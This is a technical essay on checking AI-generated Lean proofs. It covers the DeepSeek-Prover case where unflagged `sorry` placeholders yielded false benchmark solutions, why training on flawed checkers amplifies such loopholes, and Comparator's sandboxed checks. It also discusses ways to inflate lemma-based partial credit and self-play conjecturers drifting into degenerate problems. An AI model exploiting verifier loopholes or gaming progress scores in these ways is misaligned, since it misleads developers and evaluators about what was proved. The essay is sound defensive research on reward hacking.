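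Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain why no warning appeared. DeepSeek used Lean 4.9.0, in which `apply?` could insert the placeholder `sorry` without logging an error. The detour through cardinals then caused an error about universes, the levels into which Lean sorts types to avoid paradoxes. This error made Lean stop before it handed the theorem to the kernel. The warning about `sorry` would have come at that later stage, so Lean printed neither a warning nor an error. The file appeared to compile, but the theorem had never entered the environment.

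One of the faulty proofs was for a 2005 Putnam problem about an n × n matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying any two different rows entry by entry and adding the results gives 0. The task is to prove that if some a × b block of the matrix consists entirely of 1s, then ab is at most n. The model's proof converted ab to a cardinal and back and called `apply?` for the inequality it was supposed to prove. It never used the orthogonality of the rows, and the claim is false without that assumption. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix filled with 1s is itself a block with ab = 4, but n is only 2. DeepSeek's automated check missed the unused assumption, though a mathematician reading the proof could have spotted it.

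The number of affected results was unclear at first. InfoQ (2025) reported that Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research institute Epoch AI, had publicly relayed the concern that the PutnamBench proofs were nonsense. Rute asked on Lean Zulip for DeepSeek to recheck all its results. He expected the miniF2F score to fall by only one problem but could not judge PutnamBench, because DeepSeek had not yet released those solutions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three faulty proofs, one from miniF2F and two from PutnamBench.

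A later experiment gives a better idea of the scale. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) ran the small DeepSeek model on 659 PutnamBench problems in Lean 4.15.0, both by sampling complete proofs independently and by tree search. The tree search proposes intermediate steps in ordinary language and makes more attempts on the branches that look promising, partly because proofs based on them have compiled. The usual check accepted a proof if it compiled and a scan found no `sorry`. They then ran an axiom audit on every accepted proof and removed those that depended on `sorryAx`.

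| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent samples | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

False proofs made up 31 to 44 per cent of the apparent solutions. Quadrupling the number of independent samples yielded one more genuine solution and four more false ones. The tree search produced more false proofs, but Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the increase to the search. Their figures support this caution, since the search also found more genuine proofs. The counts come from a single run of each method.

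Voss recalled that Lean 4.13.0 had fixed the flaw by accident, but in their experiment Vamshi and Yang could still produce proofs of this kind in 4.15.0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues date the fix to 4.20.0. In Vamshi and Yang's runs, the theorem did enter the environment, with `sorryAx` among its axioms, so the audit could find it.

Vamshi and Yang's counts are best read as minimums because their audit used Lean's own axiom listing, which may have missed some cases. In a discussion opened by Wieser (2025), *Checking axioms with leanchecker*, Thomas Zhu warned that Lean's function for collecting axioms was unreliable and returned an empty list for a known example containing a `sorry`.

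### Accidents and selection

Many people whose proofs fail a strict check have made an honest mistake. Boris Alexeev, who has used AI systems to formalise solutions to open problems, said in the discussion Rute opened in December 2025 that he had unknowingly posted proofs that used `native_decide`. The AI company Harmonic used the same tactic in its proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, reviewed those uses by hand and concluded that they were fine. Rute wrote that exploitation of Lean's quirks had been rare so far.

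A person who miscopies a statement has no particular tendency to make it easier to prove. The altered statement may well be false, in which case the proof fails and someone looks for the reason. But a system that makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever passes selects for errors that make the proof easier, even if nothing in the system represents the idea of cheating. Timothy Chow, in the same discussion, distinguishes three adversaries: an AI model that has no malicious intent but is good at finding and exploiting subtle bugs, a government trying to pass off an insecure cryptographic design, and a person who refuses to admit an error. He argues that people should say which of these a check is meant to withstand.

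### Why training can make a rare loophole common

Selection during a search affects only the proofs found in that search. If developers also train the model on the proofs that pass, the model becomes more likely to produce similar proofs.

Suppose a model finds a loophole in one attempt out of 1,000, whatever the problem. On an easy problem, which it can prove without the loophole in one attempt out of 10, about 1 per cent of the accepted proofs will use the loophole. On a hard problem, which it can prove without the loophole in one attempt out of 10,000, about 10 out of 11 accepted proofs will use it. If the rate of genuine proofs is p and the loophole rate is e, and both are small, the share of accepted proofs that use the loophole is roughly e / (p + e). This share rises with the difficulty of the problem, so a model trained on its accepted proofs learns more from the loophole on harder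 problems.

DeepSeek's training had two stages in which this could happen. In the first, the model attempted problems that earlier versions had failed to solve, which by design had a low p. Every proof that Lean accepted went into the training data. The second stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for anything else. Each round used 256 problems with 32 attempts at each, or 8,192 attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 used the loophole, it would turn up about eight times per round.

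The algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem, in its standard form by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If half of the 32 attempts pass, each success gets a weight of 1. If only one passes, it gets a weight of √31, or about 5.6. A lone success on a hard problem therefore has an especially strong effect on the model, whether or not the proof is real. Ren and colleagues restricted this stage to problems the model could already solve some of the time, which should weaken the effect. But if they used the same flawed check to select those problems, a false proof could have put a problem on the list.

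This explains how training could have led the small model to use the trick, but it does not show that it did. Ren and colleagues compare two finished models. Settling the question would require measuring how often the small model used the trick before and after reinforcement learning, and testing whether it also learns to do so under a stricter check. Vamshi and Yang found no proofs that depended on `sorryAx` from two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7-billion-parameter Kimina-Prover, although the developers of both had also trained with feedback from Lean. The DeepSeek model itself produced no successful false proofs of this kind on miniF2F or on two physics benchmarks. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Their evidence in theorem proving is one flaw and at least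 three proofs, so the claim is a reasonable design assumption but not an established finding.

A controlled experiment from outside theorem proving supports the general mechanism. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training a model with 4 billion parameters against deliberately degraded checkers, while an exact checker scored every attempt without influencing the training, so that any divergence between the two scores was visible. The model trained on the main degraded checker scored lower on the exact checker than a model trained on the exact score in every replication, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them. A second flawed checker led to even more exploitation. The paper counts mathematics among the fields that already have an exact checker. That is fair for a correct kernel, but the DeepSeek model's reward came from a larger system around the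 kernel, and that system could report success for a theorem the kernel had never checked.

Auditing the finished model's proofs removes the false ones from its score, but it cannot undo what the model learned from them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore recommend using the strictest possible verification for the training reward. Where a full replay is too slow, developers can at least run an axiom audit, which was enough to expose the `apply?` proofs in Vamshi and Yang's runs but would not detect a doctored definition.

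## How a proof is matched to the fixed statement

An axiom audit and a kernel replay can show that a submission contains a valid proof of some statement. To check that this statement is the target, a program has to compare the submission with the challenge file. The Lean Language Reference describes a check with one such program, Comparator, as the gold standard. Henrik Böving wrote Comparator at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, to support the AIMO competitions, a series of mathematics contests for AI systems. When Rute (2025), in *FRO's new verifier*, asked him how it would work, Böving replied that the user has to trust the challenge file completely, while the submission may be "arbitrarily evil".

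### The steps of the check

The user supplies the challenge file, the submission and a short configuration file, which lists the theorems to check and the axioms to permit. According to its documentation, *Comparator*, the program then takes these steps:

1. It builds the challenge file in a sandbox, which limits what a running program can do to the rest of the machine. Code that runs during the build can read any file but can write only to the project's build folder and the system's device files.
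2. It exports the compiled challenge, again in a sandbox, as a list of declarations (definitions, theorems, axioms and so on).
3. It builds and exports the submission in the same way.
4. It finds each listed theorem in both exports and compares the statements. It also compares every declaration that the statement uses, every declaration that those use, and so on. All of them must be identical.
5. It goes through everything the submitted proof depends on and rejects the submission if it finds an axiom that is not on the permitted list.
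6. It replays the submission's declarations in Lean's kernel and, if the user asks for it, in the independent kernel nanoda.

The sandbox is there because Lean runs the submission's metaprograms during the build, and one of them could try to rewrite the challenge or interfere with Comparator. Comparator also exports the challenge before it runs any of the submission's code, so later changes to the build folder cannot affect the exported copy.

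The export protects Comparator from corrupted compiled files. Lean loads a compiled file straight into memory and follows its pointers without checking them, so a corrupted file could take control of the program that reads it. If Comparator read the file directly, an attacker might make it print an acceptance without checking anything. A separate exporter therefore reads the file inside the sandbox. An attacker who took over the exporter could only send Comparator bad data, which would still have to pass the remaining steps. Exporting also reveals when a theorem never entered Lean's environment, as in the DeepSeek case, because the export won't contain it.

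The comparison in step 4 rules out added assumptions, altered definitions and redefined notation. It always includes the basic declarations that the kernel treats specially, even if the challenge doesn't mention them. For example, the kernel adds large natural numbers with a built-in routine instead of unfolding the definition of addition. If a submission changed that definition, the routine and the definition could give different answers, which might allow a proof of `False`. In October 2025 Böving acknowledged that a submission might be able to change a basic definition undetected if the challenge did not use it, though he thought such an attack unlikely.

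The axiom check catches `sorry`, axioms the generator has declared, and compiled evaluation. Comparator works from the exported proof and does not rely on `#print axioms`. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026), which describes machine-checked proofs about programs on the Ethereum blockchain, reports that this command can miss axioms that a theorem reaches through imported inductive types. That paper's project therefore traces the dependencies with its own script.

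The replay catches theorems that a metaprogram has inserted without a kernel check, as well as faulty proof terms from buggy tactics. Excluding the code for sandboxing and exporting, Comparator's own logic was only 176 lines long in October 2025, so a sceptic could read all of it.

### A two-line challenge file

The earlier claim that the product of two consecutive numbers is even fits in a two-line challenge file:

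```
def even (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k
theorem even_mul_succ (n : Nat) : even (n * (n + 1)) := sorry
```

The configuration file names the two Lean files, the theorem and the permitted axioms:

```
{ "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["even_mul_succ"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"] }
```

An honest submission repeats both lines, replaces `sorry` with a proof, and adds whatever lemmas and definitions the proof needs. These additions don't affect the comparison, which starts from the statement and follows only what the statement uses.

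Suppose the submission keeps the second line but changes the end of the first to `∃ k : Rat, n = 2 * k`, which makes every number "even". A program that compares the text of the theorem finds no difference between the two files. Comparing the elaborated statements doesn't reveal the change either. Lean translates the theorem in both files into the same expression, which applies `even` to the product of n and n + 1 and contains the name `even` but not its definition.

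Comparator then looks up `even` in each export. The challenge's definition requires a natural number k, but the submission's requires only a rational one, so Comparator rejects the submission. If the definitions had matched, it would have continued with the declarations that `even` uses, such as equality and multiplication, until it had compared everything the statement depends on.

Comparator detects redefined notation even sooner. In May 2025 Rute posted a file that makes Lean interpret the plus sign between natural numbers as multiplication and then proves 1 + 0 = 0. The file compiles, passes lean4checker and shows nothing unusual in an axiom audit, and Lean still prints the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. But the theorem's elaborated statement refers to multiplication, while the statement in a challenge file would refer to addition, so the two statements would differ.

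The comparison is just as strict about numbers. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) reports a test in which Comparator rejected the proof after a constant in the challenge was changed from 0.0005811 to 0.0005812.

### Guarantees and assumptions

If Comparator accepts a submission, its documentation guarantees that every listed theorem proves the same statement as in the challenge, uses only permitted axioms, and has a proof that the kernel accepts. (If a challenge deliberately leaves a definition for the generator to fill in, someone also has to check that definition.) The guarantees depend on several assumptions:

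- The user controls or trusts the project's build files and everything that the challenge file imports, directly or indirectly.
- Nobody has already compiled the submission, or any other potentially hostile file, in the place where the check runs.
- The sandbox works, and the submission does not exploit a bug to escape from it.
- The kernel is correct. If the user also runs nanoda, only one of the two has to be.
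- The user runs Comparator from an account without special privileges.

If these assumptions hold, the generator cannot change the target statement. It can write anything in its own files, but Comparator will accept only a proof of the statement in the challenge file, with the definitions given there.

The trusted imports matter because the challenge and the submission usually share a library. If someone had tampered with a definition in the shared copy of Mathlib, both files would use the altered definition and the comparison would find no difference. The documentation therefore allows users to download a precompiled Mathlib only if they trust that copy. Untampered versions of a library can also differ. *Lean Eval*, a benchmark that counts a problem as solved only if Comparator accepts the solution, supports two versions of Lean, each with its own Mathlib. Its automated tests check that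 every problem statement compiles in both, but not that it means the same thing in both.

The rule against earlier compilation is harder to follow. In another discussion, *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025), Boris Alexeev objected that he often works on a solution for a long time and will probably have compiled it before he checks it. Böving explained that the rule guards against code that changes files on the machine, including the challenge. Rute thought that such an attack was beyond the AI systems of the time and that Comparator was worth running anyway. He wrote this in December 2025. AI systems helped find the kernel bugs of the following summer, so his estimate of their abilities now looks optimistic. Chris Henson suggested deleting the build folder or starting from a fresh copy of the project. A fresh copy would restore an altered challenge file but would not repair an altered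 Lean installation.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures, gives the AI agent and the proof check separate containers, which are isolated environments with their own files. Neither container has network access. The agent has full access to its container and can compile whatever it likes there. Only the source code of its submission goes to the other container, where Comparator runs with a clean copy of Lean, so the check is unaffected if the agent tampers with its own copy of Lean or Mathlib.

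Not everyone who uses Comparator meets the conditions. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* says that Comparator reused files compiled earlier, outside the sandbox. This reuse weakens the guarantee against a deliberately hostile proof, but it did not affect the separate kernel checks that the paper also reports.

Comparator's documentation tells users to start it with a command that blocks a known vulnerability in landrun, the program that provides the sandbox. According to *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026), Comparator has shipped as part of Lake, Lean's build tool, since Lean 4.35.0 and now requires a different sandboxing program, bubblewrap.

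Running two kernels weakens the assumption about the kernel but does not remove it, since Kumar's disproof of the Collatz conjecture exploited a different bug in each. A user can run more kernels by hand for more confidence, including con-leche, which reportedly has a soundness proof.

### Why the challenge must not come from the generator

Comparator can show that a submission matches a challenge file, but it cannot determine who wrote the challenge. Suppose a generator produces a proof thousands of lines long that includes the `Rat` definition of `even`. If a script then extracts the main theorem and its definitions into a challenge file, it will copy that definition too, and Comparator will find no difference between the two copies. A challenge made this way will match whatever the generator proved, so the comparison provides no evidence about the target.

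Rute suggested automatically extracting the challenge from long AI-generated proofs so that people could read a small file instead of the whole proof. Böving called this "an easy trap for correctness". Rute pointed out that many proofs never had a challenge, and that extracting one afterwards was then the best anyone could hope for.

An extracted file can still be useful if a competent person reads it and decides that it states the right theorem, but the assurance is then only as good as that person's reading. Almost anyone who knows Lean would notice `Rat` in a two-line file, but checking the statement of Axiom's theorem on finite simple groups would take much more work because it comes with thousands of lines of definitions. Custom notation can also mislead a reader, so the Lean Language Reference recommends investigating it carefully. Some external checkers can print the raw statement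 in a form unaffected by changes to notation.

Rute also proposed a safer method for theorems that are easy to state. Someone restates the theorem without using the submission, and then has to derive the new statement from the original proof. If the generator had defined even numbers as those of the form k + k, the derivation would take one extra line, because k + k equals 2 · k. With the `Rat` definition it would fail, because a suitable fraction can exist when no suitable natural number does.

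People who write the challenge first can leave evidence that they did. The Calderón project recorded its challenge in a public repository on 8 October 2026, before AI agents began to formalise the proof. It provides a script that checks whether the current challenge and Lean version match the recorded ones.

### Other ways to compare

The simplest alternative is to search the submission for the exact text of the theorem and reject any file that contains a banned word such as `sorry` or `axiom`. This needs no special software, but it would miss the changed definition of `even` and Rute's redefined plus sign. It can also reject a correct proof because a banned word appears in a comment.

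Axiom Math's online tool *verify_proof* compares the types of theorems and the contents of definitions, so it would reject the `Rat` definition. However, it relies on the Lean environment to behave correctly, and a submission can use metaprogramming to make an invalid proof appear valid. Axiom says in its documentation that it does not expect to fix this, and it directs people with untrusted code to tools that run proofs in isolation.

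SafeVerify replays the compiled target file and the compiled submission in the kernel, then checks that every declaration in the target has a counterpart in the submission with the same name, kind and type. It also requires definitions to have the same content and allows only Lean's three standard axioms. According to its documentation (*SafeVerify*), it replays only the contents of the two files and takes their imports as given. It provides no sandbox, and unlike Comparator, it reads the compiled files directly.

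SafeVerify also has a gap that affects targets with unfinished definitions. If a definition in the target contains `sorry`, the submission can replace it, which is usually the intention. But the submission can also replace any finished definition that uses the unfinished one. For example, if a target leaves a function f open and defines g in terms of f, the submission can rewrite g as well as fill in f. The documentation suggests restructuring the target so that g takes the function as an input.

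Benchmark designers can add the isolation that SafeVerify lacks. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests language models on conjectures about integer sequences, compiles each submission in a separate container with a clean copy of Lean and compares the submission with the benchmark's own copy of the statement. *h1* (2026), which describes an AI theorem prover, follows a similar procedure and keeps the compiled challenge in storage that the prover cannot reach. The paper reports that the project used SafeVerify instead of Comparator because SafeVerify supports disproofs, so a fixed conjecture can be settled either way, and because Comparator's sandbox did not work on the project's machines.

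The methods leave different things for the user to trust, besides the challenge file and the kernel:

| Method | What it compares | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching and banned words | The characters in the file | That the submission has not changed what they mean or bypassed the kernel |
| verify_proof | Types and definitions | That the submission has not manipulated Lean |
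| SafeVerify | Every declaration in the compiled target file | The imports, the format of the compiled files, and whatever isolation the user provides |
| Comparator | The statement and all its dependencies | Comparator and its sandbox |

A project can also protect its statements from later edits. The Ethereum project restates 758 of its theorems exactly in a separate check, so that weakening any of them causes an error. This is useful when an AI agent keeps revising a large library. But if the restated theorems take their definitions from the same library, a weakened definition could still pass the check.

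### Correct proofs that fail the comparison

Comparator requires statements to be identical as expressions, even where the kernel would treat them as equal. For example, if the challenge statement is `odd 9` and the submission's theorem has the type `odd (3 * 3)`, Comparator rejects the submission. The generator can fix this by stating the theorem as `odd 9` and reusing the proof.

By default, verify_proof tests for definitional equality and would accept such a difference, but this test also wrongly rejects some correct proofs. The developers of Seed-Prover, a theorem-proving AI system, used it for their final results. According to Thomas Zhu, it rejected a few correct proofs after someone had added the line `open Classical` above a theorem. This line can change which procedure Lean uses to decide whether a property holds. The theorem still means the same thing, but Lean can't show by computation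 alone that the two versions are equal. The developers inspected these cases by hand.

Other false rejections come from names that Lean generates automatically. In the discussion that Patel opened, Eric Wieser warned that the same text can produce different terms in two files if Lean has already stored different names for auxiliary declarations. *AXLE* (2026), a paper about the platform that hosts verify_proof, describes a correct submission that SafeVerify rejected because some generated names in the target file had no exact counterpart. Comparator and verify_proof both accepted it because the theorem itself matched.

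False rejections like these usually waste only a little of someone's time, so a strict comparison is still preferable for final results, provided that people examine rejected proofs before reporting them as failures.

### The cost of a strict check

*AXLE* compares the speed of the three tools on 1,000 real requests, run four at a time on a machine with 16 virtual processors. The median time was under a second for verify_proof, roughly ten times as long for SafeVerify, and 95.7 seconds for Comparator. At Comparator's measured rate, 1,000 checks take almost 11 hours. Böving earlier measured 20 seconds for a single proof on one processor core.

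Comparator is slow because it builds and exports everything from scratch and replays library theorems as well as the new proof. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, where expensive graphics processors sit idle while the checker runs. In a training round of 8,192 attempts, like DeepSeek's, only the proofs that compile would need the full check. Even if only one in ten compiled, checking them with Comparator would take nearly nine hours on the machine used for the comparison.

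Böving said Comparator could save time by treating theorems from a trusted library as permitted axioms and skipping their proofs. He was reluctant to include this in the official tool, because people would no longer know exactly what a successful check meant. Rute replied that developers need a fast checker, because without one they will unknowingly train models to exploit Lean's weaknesses. He suggested using a separate, less secure version for training and keeping the slow one for benchmark results and other important proofs. Niels Voss asked that any fast version have a different name, so that nobody could confuse its results with Comparator's.

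## Sub-goals, partial credit and targets the generator chooses

Even when the target statement is fixed in advance, the generator chooses everything else in the proof, including the lemmas, which are smaller theorems it proves along the way. Most current provers split a hard target into lemmas. This freedom can make an unfinished proof look much better than it is, though it can't harm a finished one.

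### Lemmas and the connecting proof

A decomposition of a target T consists of lemmas L₁, …, Lₙ and a connecting proof, which shows that the lemmas together imply T. Three lemmas are enough for the earlier claim that the product of two consecutive numbers is even:

```
theorem even_or_odd (n : Nat) : even n ∨ odd n := sorry
theorem of_even (n : Nat) : even n → even (n * (n + 1)) := sorry
theorem of_odd (n : Nat) : odd n → even (n * (n + 1)) := sorry

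theorem even_mul_succ (n : Nat) : even (n * (n + 1)) :=
  (even_or_odd n).elim (of_even n) (of_odd n)
```

The last line is the connecting proof, which applies one of the other lemmas to each of the two cases in the first lemma.

In Lean's type theory, a connecting proof is a function that turns proofs of L₁, …, Lₙ into a proof of T. Once the generator has proved every lemma, applying the function to those proofs gives a proof term for T, which the kernel checks like any other. The check doesn't depend on who chose the lemmas or why. An easy lemma such as 1 + 1 = 2 only makes the proof longer. A false lemma can make the connecting proof trivial, because anything follows from a falsehood, but the generator can never prove that lemma.

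*Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically* (Dong, Mahankali and Ma, 2024) calls a proof locally correct if the checker accepts it with its lemmas taken as given. It is globally correct if those lemmas, and any lemmas they rely on, also have correct proofs. Only a globally correct proof establishes T. The code above is locally correct and compiles, but an axiom audit of `even_mul_succ` would list `sorryAx` until all three lemmas have proofs. Axiom Math's verify_proof has an option that lets named helper lemmas contain `sorry`. With this option on, the tool also ignores other errors and forbidden axioms inside those lemmas, so a pass shows only local correctness.

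Circular reasoning is another risk when a system assigns lemmas as separate tasks. One task might prove L₁ from T while another proves T from L₁, and the system could mark both as solved. Lean would reject the circular proof when the pieces were combined, but only after the system had wasted effort on them. The planner's instructions in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) therefore forbid any lemma that depends, even indirectly, on a theorem it is meant to help prove.

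### Nine lemmas out of ten

Suppose a generator splits the target statement T into ten lemmas. Nine are facts like 1 + 1 = 2, and the tenth restates T. The connecting proof just cites the tenth lemma. The generator proves the nine easy lemmas and reports 90 per cent progress. That is the correct share of lemmas proved, but the remaining lemma is as hard to prove as T.

A program can easily detect an exact copy of T, but the tenth lemma could also be T restated in a different form. Logic alone can't separate good decompositions from bad ones, because once the generator has proved nine lemmas, the connecting proof shows that the tenth implies T. Whatever remains is therefore always at least as strong as T, but in a good decomposition it is easier to prove. How easy it is depends on the prover, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof, so any measure of partial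 progress is an estimate.

The example suggests what a sound estimate would need:

- It should give no credit until the kernel has accepted the connecting proof.
- It should ignore lemmas that the connecting proof does not need.
- It should test the unproved lemmas for counterexamples.
- It should depend on the hardest lemma that remains, not on how many the generator has proved, so that restating T earns nothing.
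- The generator should not be able to raise it by rewording, for example by hiding a long statement behind a new definition.

### Testing the proposed measures

*Abduction Prover in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) describes Nagashima and colleagues' filter for lemmas that a program proposes. The filter keeps a candidate only if an Isabelle tactic can prove the goal from it and two counterexample finders fail to refute it. The proposition `True` fails because it doesn't help to prove anything, and `False` fails because it is refutable. But a copy of the goal passes, since it implies the goal and, if the goal is true, has no counterexample. A lemma that passes may therefore be no easier to prove than the goal.

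Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, add a measure of difficulty. Their system proves that programs meet their specifications. For each statement L, they count the logical and program operators it contains and call the result d(L). They then combine the lemmas' counts into one number and compare it with the target's:

```
D = τ · log( exp(d(L₁)/τ) + … + exp(d(Lₙ)/τ) )
S = max( 1 − D / d(T), 0 )
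```

D is a smoothed maximum, and the constant τ controls the smoothing. The connecting proof must use every lemma, and the score S drops to 0 if that proof fails or if random testing finds a counterexample to any lemma. In one of the paper's examples, a target with 18 operators splits into lemmas with 7 and 8. With τ = 1, D is about 8.3 and S is about 0.54.

This score correctly gives the ten lemmas a zero. D is at least the largest count among the lemmas, so a lemma that repeats T makes D at least d(T) and S equal to 0, even if the other nine are easy.

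But the score can also reward false lemmas, such as "no natural number equals 123,456,789". Random testing would almost certainly miss the one number for which this lemma is false. Applying the lemma to that number gives a contradiction, from which T follows. The lemma contains at most three operators, so against a target with 18 it would score above 0.8, much better than the honest decomposition. Nobody could prove the lemma, so no false theorem would result, but a model trained on this score could learn to propose such lemmas. Counting operators also ignores how hard short statements can be to prove, and Li and colleagues list this purely syntactic measure among their limitations.

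There is evidence that the score is informative. On Verina, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks, an unnormalised version separated the problems the system went on to solve from the others with an AUROC of 0.903. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one therefore had the better score about 90 per cent of the time. However, the unnormalised version measures how complex the remaining lemmas are without comparing them with the original target. Simple problems get good scores even if the decomposition achieved little, so some of the correlation may reflect how hard the problems were to begin with.

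Other systems use a language model to judge proposed steps. In Vamshi and Yang's tree search, a model rates each step out of 100, with 25 points for reducing the work left on the main theorem and 75 for building on earlier steps, not repeating them, and being specific. A restatement of the theorem should get none of the first 25 points, but it could still earn many of the other 75.

The most direct measure is how often a prover succeeds. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) defines a prover's success rate on a theorem as the probability that it generates a correct proof. It links two theorems if every prover in a chosen class has nearly the same success rate on both. If a prover succeeds on T once in 10,000 attempts and on the remaining lemma once in 100, the decomposition has helped. But two unrelated theorems that no prover in the class can prove are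 also linked, because both success rates are 0. This measure therefore can't detect progress on an open problem while every attempt at the remaining lemma fails.

For an open problem, the generator can instead report a conditional theorem that if L₁₀ holds, then T holds. Mathematicians already publish many such theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis. Someone can put the conditional theorem in its own challenge file, and Comparator can check it. Readers can then see exactly what remains unproved and judge whether it looks any easier than T.

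### How provers use lemmas

Most provers use lemmas to organise the search and count only a complete proof as a success. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) credits DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with showing that sub-goals help solve complex problems and produce training data efficiently. Its own attempts to prompt a model for decompositions had consistently low success rates.

ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025) writes lemmas before it attempts the main theorem and stores them in a pool that all its attempts can use. In the setting that uses the most compute, it first generates about 5,000 conjectures about the problem. If the problem is about an unknown function, one conjecture might be that the function is periodic or always increasing. The system then tries to prove or disprove each one, and after several days the pool contains thousands of proved facts.

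Many of these lemmas are useless for the problem. The system removes those that a language model considers unrelated or that have very short proofs, and it passes a few hundred of the highest-ranked ones to the final attempt. Its developers found that the most important lemmas were often those it had rarely managed to prove. In a setting that uses less computation, the system treats one newly proved lemma as enough progress to continue. A trivial lemma could therefore prolong a hopeless search, but this would waste only computing time. The later *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) submits one lemma at a time and keeps each one that compiles, so it need not generate the same code again.

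*Hilbert* (2025) instructs the model to first prove the main theorem in full from its sub-goals, leaving each sub-goal as `sorry`. If a sub-goal turns out to be faulty, the model revises the outline. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) does the same with a whole network of lemmas. A program checks the network for circular dependencies and for dead nodes, which are lemmas that contribute nothing to the main theorem. If the prover concludes that a lemma is false and can't be repaired, the planner drops it and finds another route. The planner must keep the main theorem's statement byte-for-byte identical to the original.

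Other systems start from failed attempts. *MechMath* (2026) replaces each broken step with `sorry` and turns the gap into a separate theorem to prove. If it extracts a gap incorrectly, the proof of that theorem will probably not fit back into the full proof. *h1* shows the prover the goal that remains at each `sorry` after every successful edit, but accepts only a complete proof.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, Google's Gemini 3 Flash proved 19.6 per cent of the Verina tasks when it wrote whole proofs, and 54.4 per cent when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro first split the tasks into lemmas. A model that the team trained for both jobs reached 68.8 per cent. Even with this model, between 45 and 59 per cent of proposed decompositions, depending on the benchmark, had a connecting proof that failed. Random testing also refuted at least one lemma in 32 to 46 per cent of runs, and the system discarded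 those runs.

### Rewarding lemmas during training

Seed-Prover's training gives a reward of 1 for a proved statement and 0 otherwise, with a formatting penalty that encourages the model to write lemmas first. Useful lemmas increase the reward only by helping the model prove the statement.

Dong and colleagues reward their model for proving a lemma it proposed, even if it fails to prove the theorem. They trained it on Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs, and 37.7 per cent of the lemmas it proved during training were not in the dataset. The share of theorems it could prove rose from 40.8 to 45.5 per cent on a held-out set and from 36.5 to 39.5 per cent on a set of newer theorems. Reinforcement learning without lemma proposals brought no improvement.

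This reward would fail the ten-lemma test as a measure of progress on the original theorem, because a lemma can be new without being useful. But the reported gains don't depend on that measure, since Dong and colleagues counted only complete proofs of theorems that the model had not chosen. A reward with known flaws can still be worth using if the final evaluation is this strict.

Reinforcement learning with Li and colleagues' score produced a smaller gain, between 1.1 and 3.2 percentage points on Verina. This was a single run, so they do not claim statistical significance. Most of the improvement came from the search procedure and from earlier training on examples written by larger models. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4*, by contrast, reports that reinforcement learning can teach a model to decompose proofs, and that working with lemmas helps the training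 get past plateaus.

Developers can also give credit for individual steps. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) combines a reward for the finished proof with one for each tactic, and treats every tactic after the first error as wrong. However, a valid tactic need not be useful. For example, swapping the two terms of a sum and then swapping them back takes two valid steps but makes no progress. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* also experimented with finer-grained rewards but had not obtained favourable results by July 2025.

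### Systems that write their own problems

A model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. Self-play addresses this by having one model, the conjecturer, write new problems for another, the solver, and training both on the results. Nobody outside the system sets these problems in advance, so the reward must discourage the conjecturer from writing trivial ones.

Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, train the conjecturer on earlier conjectures that the solver could barely prove, so the conjectures must get harder as the solver improves. Their system proved 28.5 per cent of the statements in the LeanWorkbook dataset. The previous best was 13.1 per cent, from a method that trains only on its own successful proofs.

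Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, tested this kind of training over much longer runs. Their solver makes eight attempts at each problem, and the conjecturer's basic reward is 1 − s, where s is the fraction of attempts that succeed. The reward is zero if every attempt fails or if the problem is among the easiest 30 per cent of its batch. The maximum is therefore 7/8, for a problem solved once in eight attempts.

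This reward rules out trivial conjectures but not pointless ones. Over a long run, the conjecturer learned to write convoluted statements, mostly of the form "A or B or C". Such a statement is true if any one of its parts is true, but the solver may struggle to find a part it can prove. Eventually, more than 80 per cent of the generated problems had this form, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the original problems, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length.

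Bailey and colleagues noticed the problem because they kept a fixed list of 3,323 target theorems. The solver was proving more of the conjecturer's problems than before, but doing worse on the targets than a version with a better reward. If they had counted only the self-chosen problems solved, the degenerate run would have looked better.

To prevent degeneration, they have the conjecturer write each problem as a step toward a particular unsolved target, and they add a third model, the guide, which scores the problem for relevance and simplicity. The conjecturer's reward is the basic reward multiplied by this score. With both changes, the problems stayed about as long and as simple as the targets. When the conjecturer had neither targets nor a guide, self-play was no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, even though the solver had plenty of problems to train on. Freezing the conjecturer,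 as AlphaProof did, also prevents degeneration, but the solver soon learns to solve everything a frozen conjecturer can produce.

The full method's estimated long-run solve rate on the targets was 7 per cent higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter solver had solved more of the targets than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. This shows what long training on a known list can achieve, but the budgets were very different.

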